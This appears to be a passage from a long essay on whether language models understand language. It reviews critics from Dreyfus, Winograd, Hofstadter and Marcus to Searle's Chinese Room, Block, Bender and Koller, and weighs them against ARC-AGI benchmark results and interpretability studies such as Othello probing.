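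Hubert Dreyfus later saw that learning networks differed from programs that manipulate symbols. In a 1988 essay, reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), he and his brother Stuart were more hopeful about networks that model the brain, but doubted that one would generalise as people do without a humanlike body and human needs. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to translate and to answer new questions. Their odd failures on easy questions fit the brothers' doubt, however. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus already described the original debate as part of "a bygone period of history".

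### A background that nobody can write down

Terry Winograd, whose thesis supplied the model for the Winograd schemas, had built one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s. He then came to think that the approach was mistaken. Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, give an example about a refrigerator. Someone asks whether there is any water in it, and a second person answers yes. When the first can't find any, the second explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true, but it is useless to anyone who wants a drink. The book's argument runs roughly like this:

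1. What an utterance means depends on a background of practices and assumptions that speakers share.
2. People can't make all of this background explicit.
3. A computer works only with what its programmers have made explicit.
4. So it can handle language only in narrow settings where the programmers have foreseen everything that matters.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied in a note, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986). He complained that the book hardly presented its attack, which left him little to defend against. He admitted that some of its examples were a problem for existing formal systems, but hoped to handle them with better formal systems, including treatments of context and of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

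McCarthy's formal systems never became the basis of a general language program. The second step of Winograd and Flores's argument still looks right, because nobody has written the background down. But the third step doesn't apply to a trained network, because its developers never specify what people usually want from a refrigerator. Neither side foresaw that a network trained on enough text would pick up many of the traces this shared background leaves in how people write.

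Winograd has kept his conclusion, but it is now about whether machines care. The announcement of a 2025 talk, SSIR's *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), describes the methods of current AI as "fundamentally disconnected from human concerns and meaning". Winograd's slides from that October, *What's up with AI* (2025), list ten candidates for the difference between people and computers, including understanding, and add care as an eleventh. In a 2024 essay reposted by the website More Dark Than Shark, he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" and applies it to language models. This version of the criticism no longer predicts a failure in performance, because a machine that cares about nothing could still translate every sentence correctly.

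### Hofstadter's translations

By 2018 Google Translate used neural networks and often produced fluent sentences. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who also translates literature, argued that the fluency was hollow. Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* has his account of how he works. He reads the original, lets its ideas call up related ideas, and only then looks for words in the other language. His argument was:

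1. Good translation goes from words to ideas and back to words.
2. Google Translate goes from words to words and has no ideas.
3. More data gives it more words, which won't turn into ideas.
4. So it will keep failing wherever the words alone don't determine the translation.

*Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes one of Hofstadter's tests, which describes a couple who own two of everything: "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" can mean either person's car. Google's French had "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. Hofstadter solved the problem by adding "à elle" and "à lui". *South Study Walking* (Hofstadter, 2018) compares machine and human translations of a Chinese memoir. The program wrote "South study walking" for a position at the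 imperial court.

Even critics of the essay accepted much of this. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agrees that the program usually fell short of good human translators. *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), on Language Log, objects that Hofstadter was faulting the program "for not being as good as himself".

Hofstadter's examples can't fairly test today's models, because his essay has been online since 2018 with the solutions, which the models may have learned. New texts are a better test, and his general prediction has not held on them. In WMT's yearly tests, where a translation that misses the point of a passage should lose marks, the best models have come close to human translators. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said the progress of language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

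The scores don't show which step of Hofstadter's argument was wrong. Perhaps good translation doesn't need ideas. Or perhaps he was right that it does but wrong about what more text could produce, and the newer models have formed internal states that function as ideas.

### Marcus on rules and reliability

The psychologist Gary Marcus aimed his criticism at neural networks from the start, so their success doesn't automatically refute it. In his clearest example, from *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training ends in 0. Given 1111, it tends to answer 1110. A person would infer that the output always equals the input, but the network has learned that the last digit is always 0, and training it on more numbers ending in 0 would only reinforce this.

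From cases like this one, and from later work on larger networks, Marcus drew a general argument:

1. Networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and are unreliable on others.
2. Language and reasoning depend on abstract rules that apply to any case, familiar or not.
3. More data and computing make more cases familiar but don't supply the rules.
4. So larger networks will go on making basic errors, and a reliable system will need explicit symbols and rules alongside the network.

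In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Its forecast of stalled progress was wrong, because GPT-4 appeared a year later and large gains followed. But he also expected models to remain unreliable, and they have, through several generations of much larger models. On Google's exam of elementary questions, many models had nearly all the abilities they needed but didn't use them consistently.

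It has also shrunk a great deal, by a method he didn't recommend. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, training models to reason before answering fixed a weakness that making them larger did not. That result supports the third step if "more" means more of the same training, but it doesn't support the conclusion that networks need a separate system of rules. Many current systems do, however, write and run programs, which gives a network access to exact rules without anyone building the rules in.

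### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that the tests themselves were the problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. His case against scaling can be put in four steps:

1. With enough data, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task.
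2. Skill at a known task is therefore no measure of intelligence.
3. Scaling adds experience without making a system learn more efficiently from it.
4. So larger models will keep failing at tasks that are new to them and easy for people.

He built a test to match, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles helps only indirectly.

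The prediction held for five years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, scored about 5%. Then in December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported a breakthrough by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. An early version scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing per puzzle. Halving the errors was a small gain for so much more computing, but even the lower score was 15 times GPT-4o's. Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026. Chollet was therefore right that larger pretraining runs wouldn't solve them, but if he meant that language models couldn't, he was wrong.

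The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same type and a yearly contest in which entries run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Because of the hardware limits, little of the gain can have come from extra computing at answer time. However, the entrants benefited indirectly from other people's training compute, since they could start from better open models.

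*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics processors and twelve hours of computing time. The entry compresses an open 176-billion-parameter model to fit the hardware. Several copies of the model write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another step revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

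At the other extreme, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that fits the examples and solves 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That suggests explicit search adds something, as Marcus would expect, but the best entries of 2026 scored almost three times as high.

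### Learning a game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closest to Chollet's definition. It puts a system into small games without explaining the rules or the goal, and counts the actions the system takes to finish each level. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for two ways of connecting the model to the games. In the standard setup the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories:

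| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The better scores often cost less, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it and gets less done. At low effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score by 80 points and cut the cost by 44%. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July, when two settings of this kind roughly tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had tested these models only in the standard setup would have concluded that they lacked an ability, when their low scores were mostly due to their earlier reasoning not being preserved.

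Chollet's measure is efficiency, and Astra beat people on one form of it, the number of actions needed. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than machines, and called the result a "material milestone".

Astra is still far less efficient than people by other measures. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on the best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The action count also leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. Chollet's definition takes a system's starting knowledge into account, but nobody has a way to subtract Astra's head start, which includes training on far more text than any person has read and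 possibly far more practice at similar games. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings.

The specific prediction has therefore failed three times, each time after roughly six months to five years. The definition remains, and so does the observation that machines need more prior experience than people to reach the same skill. Critics can always build a fourth test, and ARC Prize is considering one on open-ended innovation. Failure on that test would show that current systems lack something, but the results of the first three give little reason to assume that future systems will lack it too.

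### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later limits progress. In his view, general methods that can use more and more computing, chiefly search and learning, eventually perform much better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

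The record in translation and speech largely fits Sutton's lesson. Statistical methods beat grammar rules, and neural networks then beat hand-designed statistical formulas. But the lesson is about methods that can make use of computing, and it doesn't imply that more computing improves any method. Between 2001 and 2011, more computing did very little for telephone speech recognition. Robert Fortner's obituary for speech recognition fairly described a method that had stopped benefiting from computing.

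The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. He argued that researchers had moved human ingenuity into the design of networks and the collection of training data, rather than removing it. He also doubted that computing power would keep growing cheaply.

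Language models make his point harder to dismiss, because they learn almost entirely from human writing. Sutton's essay is the one people most often cite in favour of scaling language models, but he doubts that they are a good example of its lesson. In a 2025 interview he described them as a way of using massive computing but also of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

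### Not sufficient, or not the main cause?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question did not define "current approaches", so someone who expects success from larger language models plus a new training method could reasonably have given either answer. The respondents also answered before most of the ARC-AGI-2 results and all of the ARC-AGI-3 results came out.

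The survey doesn't address whether computing matters less than companies claim, although people often cite it as evidence for that. Whether more computing would reach some goal with the method unchanged is a separate question from whether computing caused most of the progress so far. Computing seems to account for somewhat more than half of recent progress in pretraining, so it may well be the main cause there. But it was not sufficient, because pretraining alone left models scoring near the bottom on ARC-AGI-1. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the winning score nearly quadrupled on limited hardware, so better methods and better starting models must have produced most of the gain.

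The critics had good evidence for the first claim. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that faster computers running the programs of 1960 would not translate well, and Chollet was right about larger models that answer without reasoning. But they were wrong to treat the failure of one method as a limit on every method that computing might make practical.

The successes of current systems don't refute the first claim, because those systems are more than scaled-up versions of older ones. They combine transformers, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, text filtered for quality, and ways of preserving earlier reasoning. To test whether scale alone would have been enough, someone would have to train GPT-2's design on GPT-2's kind of data with 2026's computing power. The 2019 collection that Patel and Han used is so small that such a run would use up its text almost at once,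 and the developer would have to choose new data.

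## Arguments that no level of performance would be understanding

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Chollet each named tasks they expected machines to fail, and machines later did many of them. Other critics have argued that no test performance, however good, would amount to understanding. They hold that a machine could answer every question in perfect Chinese and still not understand a word of it.

### The Chinese Room

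In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could work out that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers said that a program like this literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. He uses the rules, which identify symbols only by shape, to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's.

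He also answers questions in English equally well. He understands the English questions but not the Chinese ones, though nobody outside could tell this from his answers. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, turns the story into an argument with three premises, which he calls axioms:

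1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols, and the rules never mention what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meanings. Someone thinking about an election has thoughts that are about the election.
3. Form is not enough for meaning. The man in the room has all the rules and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Searle still held that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He left open whether something made of silicon could think if it had the same relevant causal powers as a brain.

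More computing power makes no difference to this argument. Anything that many processors can compute in parallel, one processor can compute step by step, and so could the man with his rule book. Searle also imagines a "Chinese gym" full of people who don't know Chinese, each doing the work of one unit in a neural network, and says that neither the people nor the gym understands Chinese. In the 1980 article he says that the computer's understanding is zero, whereas his own understanding of German is partial, so if he is right, more computing power would not give the computer any understanding.

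The room would be very slow. A language model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 billion operations for each token it writes. At one operation per second, the man would take about 2,000 years per token and about two million years for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Several of Searle's critics think this slowness distorts people's reactions to the story.

### The man and the system

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that one of the symbols means "hamburger".

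This answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a counterexample from Jack Copeland, in which parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person can't. It also describes a refinement called the virtual mind reply. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will be about the character the program describes, not Searle, and will express that character's memories and opinions. If anyone understands Chinese, it is that character. The same man could run a second program in Korean, whose character denies knowing any Chinese.

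The mathematician Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such a character could understand anything while the person doing all the work noticed nothing. But implausibility is a weaker objection than the one Searle claimed to have. The reply shows only that the man's ignorance can't settle whether the room understands. That removes much of the support for the third premise, which the story was meant to establish.

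### A dark room with a magnet

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought his argument was bad. In their view the third premise already contains most of the conclusion, and the story makes it tempting without showing that it is true. They constructed a parallel argument against the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

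1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.

So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. Anyone can support the third premise by waving a magnet in a dark room, because the room stays dark. Yet the conclusion is false. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the hand moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for the waves to be visible. A critic in the 1860s might have insisted that frequency had nothing to do with light, just as Searle insists that speed and size have nothing to do with understanding.

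The Churchlands also estimate how many people the gym would need. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 1,000 connections each, so a faithful copy would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the population of the Earth. If someone assembled that many people correctly, the Churchlands would expect the result to think, though slowly.

Searle replied that the analogy fails because symbols as such, unlike electromagnetic waves, have no physical effects. Physicists could discover that waves produce light, but no one will discover hidden physical powers in ones and zeros. He added that nothing in the room makes the symbols Chinese. The man could treat them as moves in a chess game, and a passer-by could read them as predictions about the stock market. The same problem arises with the program that tracks Anna's walk, which can be read equally well as street directions or as bookkeeping.

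Searle's first point is less decisive than it looks, because a running computer is a physical object, and its program determines what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are only symbols, symbols aren't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle would accept that a physical process might produce meaning, but says it would do so because of its material, not its program. Neither side has shown which of the two matters, so the luminous room doesn't refute his conclusion, though it does show that people's reactions to a slowed-down, scaled-down version of a process are poor evidence about the real one.

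The Churchlands doubted the AI programs of the time for their own reasons, which did concern scale. They wrote that faster machines and bigger memories had begun to bring smaller gains in the late 1970s. Electronic signals travelled about a million times faster than those in nerves, but programs for recognising objects were still much slower than eyes and brains. They blamed the design of the programs and expected networks modelled on the brain to do better. That forecast has turned out well, though it concerned performance rather than understanding.

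### Is speed part of understanding?

Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, gives speed a larger role. He argues that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however elaborate its thoughts. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one can steer a body through the world. He would say that the fast machine literally has a mind, and he might deny that the slow one does. He thinks speed matters only relative to the surroundings, so the slow machine would do just as well if the world slowed down by the same factor.

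Dennett also suspected that electronic computers might never be fast enough. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times the speed of the best parallel machines then available. He said he would bet that any robot as quick-witted as C-3PO from *Star Wars* was controlled by an organic brain. A single leading AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and language models converse faster than people can type. He wouldn't yet have lost the bet, because it concerned a robot moving around in the world, but the hardware estimate no longer supports it.

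Searle answered this chapter in an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He said that Dennett had mistaken a claim about meaning for one about consciousness, since the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese even unconsciously. He also accused Dennett of assuming that anything that behaves as if it had a mind must have one, which the thought experiment was meant to disprove. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doesn't side with Searle on the systems reply, also thinks slowness is irrelevant. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

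Maudlin's example is hard to answer if the subject is understanding rather than quick-wittedness. Even on Dennett's view, speed is a threshold. A machine must be fast enough to keep up with its surroundings, but making it ten times faster than that doesn't give it ten times as much mind.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Searle leaves open what the rules in his book are like. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes the simplest possible kind. A large team writes down every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

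The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Searle says that no program is enough for understanding, but Block rules out only one kind, and he allows that a machine with real methods of learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own.

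*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. But if the team has done its job, nobody could find that fault by talking to the machine for an hour.

The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. Block uses a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He also describes a tree that stores a single reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's 50 sentences branch, so the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ endings. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. If each particle could store one ending, there would be enough particles for only five exchanges.

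Block replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to converse sensibly, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. He is right, but size matters a great deal to people who ask whether actual machines understand, because they want to know what good performance is evidence of. A 32-billion-parameter model fits into about 64 gigabytes, and its 18 trillion training tokens amount to less than a trillion sentences, under a thousandth of Block's 10¹⁵. If it responds sensibly to almost any sentence, it can't be looking most of them up, so it must have learned regularities that let a small store cover a huge number of cases.

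The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw the task of intelligence as avoiding searches that grow exponentially. Block considers adding such a condition to the definition of intelligence. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a version of his machine with a small vocabulary and some conversational tricks might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify. He also points out that adding the condition would mean accepting his main claim, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

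Good performance from a compact system is evidence of internal structure, but it doesn't show which structure. The system could have a model of the world, or it could rely on any of many clever shortcuts that are more than a lookup table but less than such a model. Scaling can strengthen the evidence against shortcuts, because a larger model succeeds in more situations and this is harder to do with shortcuts. It can also weaken that evidence, because a larger model can memorise more.

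### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed at language models in particular. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018. Their case concerns what a system can learn from text:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, and that intention is normally about something outside language.
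2. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions.
3. A learner who sees only one side of a relation can't work out the other side.
4. So a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

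The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what rope or a coconut is, so it can't build the catapult or tell whether it would work. But B has often praised A's ideas, so the octopus can send a reply such as "Cool idea, great job!", which satisfies A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus can't help, because nothing like this has ever come up on the cable. Bender and Koller say that the octopus never knew what any of the words meant, and that A had been supplying the meaning of its messages.

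Current chatbots give reasonable advice about bears and sticks, so the example no longer works as a prediction about them. If A and B sent 10,000 words a day for ten years, the octopus would have about 37 million words to learn from. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens has roughly half a million times as much, including plenty of advice from people who have met bears. Bender and Koller can accept this, because their conclusion is about meaning, not useful replies. But the bear example made the missing meaning visible, and without it readers have to rely on the second and third steps.

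The second step is weaker than it first appears. Bender and Koller offer another example, a model trained on a huge amount of Java code with no information about what the programs do. If asked to run a program, it would have no basis for working out the result. Real collections of code, however, contain tests stating, for example, that a function given 2 and 3 should return 5, so the text records some of what the code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that a learner can use such statements to reproduce the meanings of a language in which each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In languages where the value depends on context, there are cases that no algorithm can learn this way. Human languages depend heavily on context, so this is a real limit that extra computing can't remove. But it rules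 out only a general guarantee of exact learning, and people don't learn their languages exactly either.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first step in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). Many words refer to nothing that anyone could point to, and people understand words for things they have never encountered. Piantadosi and Hill favour a theory in which a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Under this theory, knowing what "uncle" means largely involves connecting it correctly with "brother", "parent" and "child". A language model could learn such roles from text. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data and training objective are not enough to tell.

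The weakness of this theory is that relations don't determine which things they relate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 that there is always some way to swap what words refer to that fits an entire language. We could let "Paris" refer to Rome and "Rome" to Paris, and adjust every other word to match, so that "is the capital of France" applies to Rome. Every true sentence would remain true. This works for a language of any size, so more text can rule out simple swaps, like the one that turned Anna's walk into bookkeeping, but not contrived ones like this.

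Putnam's result applies to people too, if we consider only what is in their heads. Something further must tie their words to particular things, such as having seen Paris or having talked to people who have. A language model has a version of the second tie, because people who had seen Paris wrote some of its training text. Whether that is enough depends on what reference requires, which philosophers haven't settled even for human speakers.

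*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, suggests that a text-only model may need only a few examples to connect words to what they describe. Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples linking a word such as "left" to a position in a small grid, then tested them on related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could extend the mapping to several words it had not been shown. It had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another. Searle would still object, because the grid was also made of symbols.

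### Pictures, sound and action

Many leading models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and reinforcement learning lets them run programs and learn from the results. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form alone, so it does not apply to these models in the same way. They accept that a system could learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. In their view, the kind of data matters, and a thousand times as much text could not replace a modest number of labelled photographs.

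Searle argues that a computer still wouldn't understand if it had cameras and arms, as the "robot reply" to his Chinese room argument proposes. In his answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a tape in the corner of the room prints a stream of digits, and the rule book tells the man inside how to use them. The digits come from a camera, but the man doesn't know that, and they only give him more work. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world. When a person sees a hamburger, the brain also receives unlabeled signals, in its case from nerves.

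Merullo, Castricato and colleagues found a more direct connection between text and images in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They froze a network trained on images and a language model trained on text, then trained only a linear conversion from the image network's internal numbers to the language model's. The language model could then write captions for pictures. A linear conversion can stretch and rotate a set of points but can't reorganise it in complicated ways, so the text-only model must already have arranged at least some concepts much as the image model had. None of these philosophical arguments rules out this evidence about internal structure.

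### Board states inside a network

The clearest evidence of internal structure comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games. Its input was only lists of moves such as "E3", with no description of the board or of the rule that placing a disc flips the opponent's. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The result was almost as good when the researchers removed nearly a quarter of all possible games from the training data and tested the network on those, so it can't have been recalling games from its training.

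They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when it was trained on a network with random parameters. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers to flip a disc halfway through a game. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. Block's lookup machine would fail this test because it has no internal representation of the board to alter.

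This shows understanding in the sense of internal structure, for one small and perfectly regular world. It provides little evidence about the fuller sense of meaning, and it doesn't test the effect of scale, because the network was tiny. There is some evidence on size from ordinary language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to estimate the positions of cities from models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the estimates were generally better for larger models.

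However, a model can make good predictions without accurately representing the underlying structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through New York. One model gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, a weakness that a test without road closures would not have revealed.

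### Are larger models becoming more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues made the bolder claim that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. To compare a language model with an image model, they took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image model represented most similarly. They then made the same kind of list from the language model's representations of the captions, and counted how many pictures appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with image models, even though the language models were trained only on text and the image models only on pictures.

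If this is right, it partly answers the octopus argument, because text and pictures are both traces of the same world, and a good enough predictor of either would recover some of the same structure. But the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. The researchers didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

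Results from 2026 both support and limit the claim. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* makes a similar case for language models alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found that common measures of similarity rise with the width and depth of the networks even when there is no real similarity to find. After correcting for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours survived, including between text and images. Larger models thus seem to converge on which items are similar, but not on how all the items are arranged. Two models can also converge on the same mistake or the same human habit of description, so agreement is only indirect evidence that they represent the world accurately.

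### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues examined a different gap, between explaining a concept and applying it. The title refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates rhymes, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly identifies the word as not rhyming.

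"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a rhyme scheme, for example, can normally recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still often misjudged whether something was an example of it, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. Guessing is right half the time on such questions, so they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

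Students also recite definitions that they can't apply, so the failure is not unique to machines. It is a failure of performance, because a system that understands a concept in that sense should handle new cases of it. It also suggests a structural problem, that whatever produced the definition was not guiding the classification. Unlike Searle's gap, this one can be measured and could close. The study didn't compare models by size, so it can't show whether more computing would help.

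Models in 2026 differed widely in how consistently they answered Google's elementary questions, so this kind of reliability clearly can improve, at least through some mix of size and training. Searle would consider even a score of 100% irrelevant to understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues would accept it as good evidence of understanding, but only if the questions covered the mistakes models make as well as those people make.
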